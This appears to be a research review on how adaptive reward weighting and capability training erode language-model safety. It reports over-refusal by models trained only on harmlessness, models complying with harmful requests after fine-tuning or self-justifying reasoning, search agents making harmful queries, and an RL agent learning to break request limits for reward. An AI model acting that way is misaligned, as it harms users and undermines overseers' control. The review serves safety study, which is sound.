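Giving harmlessness too much weight causes problems, most directly by slowing learning on the other objectives. When GradNorm gives harmlessness 89% of the weight, mathematics gets about 6%, a sixth of what it would get under an equal split. A developer who sees mathematics stall may well respond by removing harmlessness from the weighting rule or from the training run.

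The extra weight also amplifies noise. A 2017 thesis, *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, describes a method that rescales every task's gradient to the same size. It suggests that late in training this may enlarge small gradients that are mostly noise and jolt the network into a bad state, so it freezes the scaling factors before then. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues report a similar problem with uncertainty weighting in their artificial test problems. The weights grew quickly as the losses fell, which raised the overall learning rate, and training deteriorated after a fast start.

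For harmlessness, part of the noise would come from the classifier. If it rates 98% of the model's responses safe and half of its "unsafe" verdicts are wrong, half of the corrections push the model away from acceptable answers. With a weight of 25 instead of 1, those mistakes could teach the model to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). None of these papers tests whether this happens.

The GradNorm experiments also suggest that a task can perform well with very little weight. On an enlarged set of room photographs, the algorithm cut the weight on depth estimation to below 0.10 (equal weighting would be 1). The training loss for depth ended much higher than with equal weights, but the error on new images was about 5% lower, which suggests that equal weighting had caused the network to overfit. At a higher $\alpha$, the weight fell below 0.02 without hurting depth performance. In the test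 on faces, the task of locating the eyes, nose and mouth often ended with a weight of 0.01 or less and lost no accuracy.

This is evidence that a task with a tiny weight need not decay, but it may not carry over to language models. Each vision task had its own output layer, and the optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small weight hardly slows learning in a layer that serves only one task. A language model has no separate output layer for harmlessness. The vision tasks also overlap, since estimating the angle of a wall helps to estimate its distance.

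### Large gradients on an easy task

MGDA and GradNorm over-weight harmlessness only if its gradient is small. An experiment on language models contradicts the usual intuition, stated in *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023), that tasks with small gradients have converged and tasks with large ones have not.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. One set of runs mixed code, an arithmetic puzzle, competition mathematics and questions about financial reports. Another mixed the difficult mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, the somewhat easier MATH, and a set of basic arithmetic problems. Every task had an equal chance of selection. Noise makes the gradient of a batch look larger than the true gradient, so Wu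 and colleagues split each batch in two and multiplied the two halves' gradients together to remove this bias. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the model's last attention block.

In the mathematics runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other datasets, or about 5.7 times as large without squaring. Arithmetic still had the largest gradients after it had almost stopped improving, which happened early in the run, and the model finished at 99.2% accuracy on it. The ratio may have been lower than 33 by the time arithmetic was mastered, because the gradients of all tasks shrank during training. In the four-domain runs with the same model, code had the lowest gains, although its squared gradients were up to 15 times those of MATH.

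Wu and colleagues then tested whether large gradients were nonetheless a useful guide. They sampled tasks according to gradient size, with a minimum of 10% for each, and compared average test accuracy with equal sampling:

| Model | Four domains: equal | Four domains: by gradient | Mathematics: equal | Mathematics: by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
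| Llama, 3 billion | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the comparison where it fell most, arithmetic rose from 99.2 to 99.6 while DeepScaleR fell from 41.4 to 34.2. These results are good evidence that sampling by gradient size brings no benefit, but weaker evidence that it does harm. In a separate run at a temperature that made the sampling almost equal, the Llama model's average was still 2.9 points below the equal-sampling run, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that. Wu and colleagues do not claim that sampling by gradient size is consistently worse.

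Their explanation uses a standard result about well-behaved functions. For a function $f$ with minimum $f^*$,

$$2\mu \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{f - f^*} \;\le\; 2\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe how steeply $f$ can curve. Within one task, the squared gradient is therefore roughly proportional to the room for improvement. Different tasks have different values of $\mu$ and $\beta$, so a task that is nearly finished but steep can have a larger gradient than one with far to go. Language models do not strictly satisfy these conditions, and Wu and colleagues found no simpler cause. Reward, advantage and the length of prompts and responses all failed to explain the differences between tasks.

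A saturated task's gradient is thus smaller than it was earlier, but not necessarily smaller than other tasks' gradients are now. If the harmlessness gradient were 5.7 times as large as the others, instead of a tenth as large, its predicted share would fall from 98% to 1.5% under MGDA and, for a model that was safe from the start, from 89% to 12% under GradNorm. Nobody seems to have published the relative size of the harmlessness gradient, so a developer would have to measure it before trusting either method.

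The result also affects the effective shares calculated earlier, which count the prompts that produce a gradient but not how large each gradient is. If a useful harmlessness prompt moved the model 5.7 times as far as any other useful prompt, an effective share of 7% would supply about 30% of the total movement. The result also weakens the case for SEC, DUMP and PAC, which rely on absolute advantages. Wu and colleagues found that larger advantages come with larger gradients within a task, but that the gradient size for a given advantage differs greatly between tasks.

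Even a gradient that really is close to zero does not mean that a task is secure. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Mathematics reached 66.5 after its own stage and fell to 57.7 after the two later ones. Yet when they trained on all four domains together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost perpendicular, with no sign of overall conflict. They write the damage to an earlier objective as

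$$\Delta = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta$$

where $g$ is that objective's gradient at the end of its own training, $\delta$ is the later change to the parameters, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of its loss along the way. When $g$ is near zero, the curvature term can still be large. In the directions they examined, the mathematics loss curved four to seven times as sharply as in comparable random directions. MGDA's promise to improve every task covers only the gradient term, so a series of ordinary-sized steps could still damage a mastered objective.

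### The case for fixed weights

A developer could avoid these problems by choosing good weights once and leaving them alone. Vandenhende and colleagues compared the methods with fixed weights from a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. One dataset had two related tasks and the other had five more varied ones. The figures are average percentage changes relative to training a separate network for each task:

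| Weighting | Two tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.41 | −3.99 |
| Fixed, from grid search | +0.41 | −2.86 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −0.23 | −4.60 |
| Dynamic Weight Average | −0.28 | −2.94 |
| GradNorm | +1.45 | −3.97 |
| MGDA | +0.02 | −6.81 |

Only GradNorm beat the fixed weights with two tasks, and no method beat them with five. In the five-task setting, the best weight for edge detection was 100 times the weight for labelling objects, and Vandenhende and colleagues suspect that GradNorm cannot handle such an imbalance. MGDA failed to learn edge detection properly. The edge loss was much smaller than the others, but its gradient often conflicted with theirs, and MGDA gave it a small weight. So MGDA does not always give a small loss a large weight when there are more than two tasks.

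The original papers, however, report that balancing methods beat fixed weights. In one test, Kendall and colleagues got a depth error of 0.533 pixels with learned weights, against 0.573 with the best fixed weights they tried. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained 100 networks with random fixed weights, and none matched GradNorm. These gains may partly reflect weak baselines, because in the survey all the balancing methods looked better than separate networks when the researchers put less effort into tuning the latter.

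The GradNorm paper itself contains good evidence for fixed weights. Its researchers averaged each task's weight over a GradNorm run, then trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. With one of the two network designs, the fixed weights did slightly better than GradNorm on two of three tasks, on both versions of the room dataset, but with the other design GradNorm was better on all three. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding suitable weights, not from changing them during training. The small gains from adaptive mixtures in *DataFlex-RL* suggest the same for language models.

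Wu and colleagues disagree in the case of reinforcement learning. They argue that equal mixing under-trains tasks with small gradients, and they call for methods that correct the gradients directly. But they did not test such a correction or compare one with carefully tuned fixed weights.

Fixed weights have a clear advantage for harmlessness because its weight does not fall when its score stops improving. But they don't help if safety declines, and the result depends on what the developer tunes them for. The survey's measure averages the relative change on each task, so a fall in harmlessness from 98% to 95% counts as a loss of about 3%, which a rise in mathematics from 40% to 41.2% could cancel. A grid search using this measure would therefore allow unsafe responses to rise from 2% to 5%, two and a half times as many, in exchange for slightly better mathematics. None of these vision benchmarks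 included a safety objective, though later methods adapt the weights of several rewards, including safety.

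## Adaptive weights when safety is one of the objectives

A few studies of adaptive weighting in language models include a safety reward. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue generally for changing weights during training. Some objectives are easier than others, and under fixed weights an easy objective that has levelled off keeps its full weight for the rest of the run. They consider this a waste of learning effort and would rather shift the weight to objectives that can still improve.

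### Weights that follow the gradients

Their main method scores every response on each objective and adds up the scores with weights $w_i$. After each step it updates the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle g_i,\; \sum_k g_k \Big\rangle$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$ and $\tau$ is a step size. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. The sum includes the inner product of $g_i$ with itself, so an objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if training on it also improves the others.

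Suppose the harmlessness gradient is zero, while mathematics and code have perpendicular gradients of length 1. Harmlessness has an influence $I$ of 0, so the exponential doesn't change its weight. The other two have an influence of 1, so their weights grow, and dividing by the total reduces harmlessness's share. That share drops from 33% to 16% once the step sizes add up to 1, and to 6% once they add up to 2. Starting from equal weights, an objective with no gradient can never gain share, because the influences add up to the squared length of the combined gradient, which can't be negative.

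An objective that conflicts with the rest can lose weight even faster. Suppose the harmlessness gradient has length 0.1 and is at 120° to the combined gradient of the other two. Its influence is then 0.01 − 0.07 = −0.06, so its weight shrinks even before the division. A negative inner product means that small steps which improve mathematics and code make the model less safe, so the rule would lower the weight of harmlessness just when the other objectives are making it worse. The harmlessness gradient should grow as failures become more common, but in this example it would have to become seven times as long before its influence turned positive.

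Lu and colleagues prove that the weights can't collapse completely. If the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to approach a limit $\ell$, then

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \le \frac{w_i^{(0)}}{w_j^{(0)}}\, e^{2KC^2\ell}$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $C$ is the greatest length a gradient can have. This rules out a weight of exactly zero but is a very weak floor. With three objectives, $C = 1$ and $\ell = 1$, it allows a ratio of about 400, which could leave harmlessness with 0.1% of the weight. The shrinking step size also makes recovery harder, because an objective that starts to decline late in the run can regain little of the weight it lost earlier.

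### Conciseness and code security

Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Even so, answers were shorter with adaptive weights than with equal fixed weights under all three learning algorithms they tried. Under GRPO, answers averaged 650 tokens with adaptive weights and 861 with fixed weights, at almost the same accuracy (83.6% and 83.0%).

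This is some evidence that an objective can lose weight without getting worse, but it applies poorly to harmlessness. The weight fell only to 0.2, which is 60% of the original. The conciseness reward compares each response with the average length of earlier ones, so the target moves as answers get shorter and the objective never reaches a ceiling. The figures are also averages over each run's best checkpoints (those that no other checkpoint matches or beats on every objective), which could hide a late decline.

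It is also unclear whether the weight on conciseness fell because conciseness had saturated. In separate runs with a single reward each, the accuracy and clarity models stayed similar, while the conciseness model drifted away from both. Accuracy and clarity therefore raise each other's influence in the formula, but neither raises the influence of conciseness. Harmlessness could lose weight for the same reason while it was still improving.

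Lu and colleagues' test on SafeSQL is more relevant to safety. The model writes code that builds database queries, with one reward for retrieving the right data and another for resisting injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in the input. Both of their adaptive methods found better trade-offs between accuracy and security than fixed weights did, and the gradient-based one did best overall. The other method keeps the relative weights fixed and increases the whole reward when a checkpoint reaches a new best trade-off. But they plot the weights only for the mathematics objectives, so we can't tell from the plots whether the weight on security fell, rose or stayed the same.

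### Two rewards on the same response

In the running example, harmlessness has its own prompts, but most tests with a harmlessness reward score each response for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A low weight on harmlessness is more dangerous in these tests, because the harmful requests stay in the batch and the helpfulness reward can favour answering them.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the extreme case, training on one reward alone, as a baseline. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, gave safe responses to 69% of the test prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. That share fell to 39% after training on the helpfulness reward alone and rose to 99% after training on the harmlessness reward alone, but the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

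*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) examines why the two rewards conflict. The researchers sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each of a set of purely harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each response was safe, and a language model rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness rating, and drawing more samples did not raise the best ratings. In their account, helpfulness is the reward that varies too little on these prompts. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, and a purely harmful request leaves little room for a response that is both safe and helpful.

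In this situation, the harmlessness reward is near its maximum and the helpfulness reward is near its minimum, so a rule that favors objectives with more room to improve would shift weight to helpfulness. That would be the wrong adjustment, because the easiest way to increase the helpfulness reward is to comply with the request.

Huang and colleagues change the prompts instead of the weights. They rewrite harmful requests so that each also contains something the model can properly help with. They then train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

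| Training data for a Llama-3 model | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary mixture of safety and helpfulness data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Original prompts, response pairs selected by reward | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Rewritten prompts | 96.5% | 79.1% |

Choosing better response pairs for the original prompts already gave most of the gain in harmlessness, so the rewriting mainly improved helpfulness. None of these runs used adaptive weights.

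### Gradient rules compared with fixed weights

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose GAPO, a variant of MGDA meant to stop the objective with the smallest gradient from dominating the update. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before solving MGDA's minimum-norm problem.

With two objectives and $p = 1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1, and the solution always gives each a weight of one half. Harmlessness contributes as much to the update as helpfulness, however short its original gradient, so the rule protects a flat objective. With $p = 2$ and perpendicular gradients, the rescaling cancels out and the rule reduces to equal fixed weights.

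| Training | Safe responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe responses, HH-RLHF | Helpfulness score, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 75.2% | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 38.9% | 51.3% | 9.5 |
| Harmlessness reward only | 99.5% | 99.8% | −7.2 |
| MGDA | 79.6% | 84.0% | 7.3 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 83.8% | 89.5% | 7.5 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 82.2% | 88.9% | 7.7 |

The second set of test prompts, HH-RLHF, comes from Anthropic. The model that scored harmlessness in these tests also supplied the reward during training, which may inflate the scores of all the trained models.

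These results provide little evidence about whether adapting the weights helps. In their appendix, Li, Zhang and colleagues give an update formula that applies the solution to the original losses, not the rescaled ones. If their code follows this formula, GAPO with $p = 1$ is training with equal fixed weights, so fixed weights beat MGDA in these results. Their explicit comparison with a fixed weighted sum of rewards uses another variant, which rescales the gradients and then applies weights chosen by the user. That variant gave better trade-offs when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse ones at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods keep their weights constant, so this comparison tests the effect of rescaling.

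Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, begin with the user's weights and add a correction. Their method, RACO, adapts conflict-averse gradient descent to preference pairs:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The method chooses the $p_i$ to favour the objective that would otherwise improve least, and $c$ limits the size of the correction. The correction can only add to an objective's coefficient, so harmlessness always keeps at least the coefficient the user gave it, and often gets more. For example, suppose the weights are equal, $c = 0.4$, and the harmlessness gradient is perpendicular to the helpfulness gradient and a tenth as long. The coefficients are then 2.5 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness.

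Chen, Li and colleagues tested RACO on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The baselines were a fixed weighted loss and AMoPO, another method that trains on several kinds of preference. GPT-5.1 judged the comparisons, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and 43% to 79% when harmlessness had that weight. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, for which chance alone can easily shift a win rate by five points.

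At high harmlessness weights, RACO's models scored slightly lower than the baselines on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness. That may be a good trade, but a developer who chose those weights to maximise safety would get a less safe model than with the baselines.

### Adaptive sampling with fixed reward weights

Liu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MRACL*, leave the reward weights fixed and change which prompts the model sees. Each prompt $q$ has a record of its latest rewards, and the sampler favours prompts with a low value of

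$$SP(q) = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big) W_{\text{cap}} + \frac{t}{T}\, W_{\text{opt}} - 0.2\, W_{\text{evo}}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last. $W_{\text{cap}}$ measures how far the prompt's rewards are from the average over all prompts. $W_{\text{opt}}$ is small when the rewards are low and evenly balanced, so late in the run the sampler turns away from prompts with high rewards. $W_{\text{evo}}$ adds up the squares of the latest changes in reward and counts declines as negative, so a prompt on which the model is getting worse loses priority for a while.

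The sampler can't leave any prompt undrawn for long. It rescales the scores to a range of 2, which limits the odds between any two prompts to about 7 to 1, and adds a bonus for prompts it has rarely drawn. By the end of a 120-step run, the bonus is 1.9 higher for a prompt it has never drawn than for one it has drawn twice, a difference of nearly the full range of the scores.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 15,000 prompts with rewards for truthfulness, helpfulness, uncertainty and instruction following. Harmlessness was only part of the evaluation. These are the rates at which a judge preferred each trained model's responses to the original model's on harmlessness, for two sets of prompts:

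| Sampling | HelpSteer2, step 50 | HelpSteer2, step 100 | UltraFeedback, step 50 | UltraFeedback, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 53.0 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| DUMP | 55.0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 54.0 |
| SpeedRL | 54.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| MRACL | 55.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |

SpeedRL selects prompts with a certain range of success rates. The declines under DUMP and SpeedRL are at most 1.5 points, on 200 prompts with three responses each, which is less than the sampling error of at least 2 points. Liu, Huo and colleagues nevertheless present the declines as a sign that these methods handle conflicting objectives badly. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, DUMP scored slightly higher than training with no curriculum (58.1 against 57.3).

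They also ran a 50-step experiment on safety data that did train harmlessness, along with helpfulness. The harmlessness reward stayed above 9 out of 10 and rose under all four sampling methods, with MRACL, DUMP and SpeedRL finishing at about the same level. This is the closest published test of a progress-based sampler when the harmlessness score is near its ceiling, and it shows no loss of safety. However, every prompt carried both rewards, so a sampler could not reduce training on harmlessness prompts without also reducing training on helpfulness prompts.

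### Newer rules that discount a saturated reward

Two methods from the summer of 2026 reduce the weight of a mastered objective by design. SA-MRPO, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiplies each objective's weight by

$$(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

where $s$ is its average reward as a fraction of the possible range. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, make the weight proportional to the standard deviation of the reward divided by its mean. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, that ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$.

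If mathematics stays at 40% and code at 50%, the two rules give harmlessness these shares of the total weight:

| Safe responses | SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | SAW |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 6% |
| 95% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 15% | 18% |

Like the effective share under GRPO, these weights depend on the current score, not its recent change. But harmlessness regains weight late, and neither rule restores its original weight of one third, even at 80%.

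SA-MRPO can also reinforce an unsafe response that equal weights would discourage. Suppose one of 16 responses to a harmful request is unsafe but more helpful than the others. Its advantage is −3.9 for harmlessness and, say, +1 for helpfulness. With equal weights the total is −2.9, so training makes the response less likely. If harmlessness averages 98% and helpfulness 40%, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 1$ gives them weights of 0.02 and 0.6. The total is then about +0.5, so training makes the response more likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that such reversals occur above a threshold value of $\gamma$, about 0.4 in this example. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't require the model to preserve a mastered objective.

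Neither paper tests safety. In the tests they report, mastered objectives held up well. Under SA-MRPO, easier objectives such as response length and format stayed near the levels already reached, while accuracy on mathematics improved in 12 of 15 comparisons. In a tool-calling task, SAW sped up learning of the required format and hardly changed the correctness reward, which had saturated early. But a correct tool call needs the right format, so those two objectives are more compatible than helpfulness and harmlessness are when a request is harmful.

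*JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training a small model to judge other models' answers, reduces the weight of a mastered reward more cautiously. Each reward's weight rises quickly when the reward is below its target and falls slowly when it is above. If harmlessness had a target of 98%, a drop to 95% would raise its weight at once, regardless of progress in mathematics and code. The rewards in *JudgePanel* measure the quality of judgements, so the rule remains untested on safety.

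### The missing record of the safety weight

None of these studies reports how the weight on a safety objective changed during training, so none can show that an adaptive rule cut that weight and that the model then became less safe. Chen, Li and colleagues plot their correction weights over time, but only for a summarisation task.

The nearest case is Safe RLHF, a baseline in the GAPO experiments that treats harmlessness as a constraint. It ended with 68.4% safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 69.2% before training. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the starting model had almost met the constraint, so the weight on harmlessness fell rapidly and the model stopped improving on it. They infer this from the final score. Even if they are right, the remaining weight was apparently enough to keep the model about as safe as before, since training the same starting model on helpfulness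 alone lowered the share of safe responses to 38.9%.

One study, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), did measure safety after its weight had dropped to zero, although on a schedule set in advance. Agents were trained first for safety and then only for helpfulness. The second stage made them somewhat less safe, but most of the gain from safety training persisted for all four starting models. Compared with the fall to 38.9%, this result suggests that dedicated safety training beforehand may protect a model when the safety reward disappears, though the two experiments used different models and different tests.

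## What happens to safety behaviour while training is aimed at capabilities

The second claim in the chain is that a model becomes less safe once it stops training on safety. Most experiments on this question leave out safety data completely, so they probably overstate the effect of a scheduler that keeps even a small share of training for harmlessness. Their results range from almost no change in safety to compliance with most harmful requests.

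### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular datasets of harmless instructions with example answers. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that got a 5.

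| Harmless dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

The Llama-2 model is close to the running example because it started with a nearly perfect safety score. Safety declined unevenly, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training on purely helpful answers may pull it away from harmlessness.

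Safety may also be easier to lose than other skills. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2 model on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders, for nine pairs of tasks. In every pair, the model lost more on the safety task when it was trained first than on the capability task when that was trained first, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. But after the first stage, accuracy was above 90% on the safety tasks and roughly 60% to 77% on the capability tasks, so safety accuracy had more room to drop. The safety tasks covered recognising toxic statements, avoiding social bias and responding well to criticism, and none tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

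Agents show a similar pattern. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks made several models less likely to refuse harmful ones, across several domains.

### How much of the loss comes from training settings

Qi and colleagues noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings often cause the problem. They fine-tuned small Llama models on Dolly and other datasets. With their initial settings, 16.0% of harmful prompts got an unsafe response. Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and how many batches contribute to each update reduced this to 4.6%, with similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality.

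They reduced it further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the parameters:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, and $\eta$ sets how slowly the average moves. The averaged model lags behind the trained one, so it stays closer to the original. Kim and colleagues think a safe model sits in a "safety basin", a region of parameter space where it stays safe, and that large or noisy steps push it out.

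This reply weakens the original finding but doesn't overturn it. Kim and colleagues count a response as safe if it contains a refusal phrase, so a response that apologises and then helps anyway would count as safe. Qi and colleagues also used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size for Llama-2, and training on Dolly still raised the model's harmfulness rate to 12.1%, so a developer may need gentler settings than the standard ones.

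Gentler settings can also slow learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that a low learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model fell short on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Kim and colleagues saw no such shortfall, possibly because their models needed to learn little to do well on MT-Bench.

The choice of data also matters. In Kim and colleagues' tests, at most 0.2% of responses were unsafe after fine-tuning on the ORCA instruction dataset, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. Two schedules that both stop training for harmlessness could therefore affect safety very differently, depending on the data they use instead and the learning rate.

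### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

All of these losses came from supervised fine-tuning, but most of the schedulers in question control reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and tested it on the other tasks and on two sets of safety prompts. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses on the untrained tasks than reinforcement learning, which caused no noticeable drop. However, their main measure averages all the untrained tasks, which could hide a small loss of safety.

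In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured safety separately. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, before and after training, and used a classifier to identify harmful responses. The table combines the results from the five datasets, weighted by dataset size.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
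| 7B base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| 7B Math | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| 7B Math | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| 7B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 32B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| 32B Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| 32B Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

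On average, the harmful share fell by 3.2 points with RLVR and rose by 24.8 points with supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety.

The average is misleading, though, for a model that starts out safe. All of the improvement came from the mathematics model, which gave harmful responses to 60% of the prompts before training. In the other four comparisons, RLVR raised the harmful share by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which had been the safest at the start. Its harmful responses became about 40% more common. That change is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but it comes from a single training run. RLVR still compares well with supervised training, because the two supervised runs that started from the same model did far more damage.

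Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report much larger losses. They tested released models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science. On 313 harmful prompts, the starting models complied less than 5% of the time and the reasoning models 60% to 95%. Most of the reasoning models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which fits the results of Cho and colleagues. But two model families, UniReason and Nemotron, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and their losses conflict with the RLVR results.

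The studies differ in ways that might explain some of the conflict. Yong and Bach compared models from many developers, so reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between a reasoning model and its starting point. The baselines also differ. In Cho and colleagues' tests, even the safest starting model gave harmful responses to nearly 10% of the prompts. They asked every model, including the starting models, to think step by step. If reasoning itself makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, their baseline already included part of the effect, and the change from training would look smaller. The studies also used different prompts, so the conflict remains unresolved.

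Yong and Bach have evidence that reasoning contributes to the loss of safety behaviour. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, the model's reasoning justified helping, for example by assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly noted that the request was harmful. The reasoning models could still recognise harm, labelling 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked directly, but they had become more likely to comply. One of them, s1.1, had been trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples, and adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety restored most refusals.

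### Rewards that favour unsafe actions

The reward in mathematics or code training usually has little to do with safety. Agent training can be different, because an unsafe action may help the agent finish the task.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on correctness and format. The trained models refused ordinary harmful requests as strongly as before, with refusal scores going from 91.8 to 92.5 out of 100 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama.

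The researchers then made the models start a search before they could refuse. The trained models often went on to make a series of harmful searches, and their query safety was up to 68.6% lower than the original models' for Qwen and up to 69.6% lower for Llama. The original models also became less safe when forced to search, but by less. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose while search safety fell. Yang and colleagues explain this by the reward, which favours queries that closely match the question, so a harmful request leads to a harmful query, even though instruction tuning had taught the models to refuse or search for something safer.

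Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a rule earns more than any permitted strategy. In one of them, an agent has to complete jobs with the help of an external service, and its instructions limit how many requests it may make to the service. It can do the required work within the limit, but extra requests produce more work and therefore more reward. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO, either on the task reward alone or with a penalty for violations:

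| Result under restricted permission | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Useful work, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Each figure comes from 48 attempts, so the difference between 72.9% and 25.0% is much larger than chance would produce. All three versions of the model met the minimum goal in every attempt. A developer who tracked only completed tasks and useful work would have seen a clear improvement with task-only training.

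Violations can become common even when only a minority of training tasks reward them. Shen also varied the share of tasks that did so. After equal amounts of training, the model committed rewarded violations in 18.8% of attempts when a quarter of its tasks rewarded them, and in 81.3% when all of them did. With continued training on the one-quarter mixture, the rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates.

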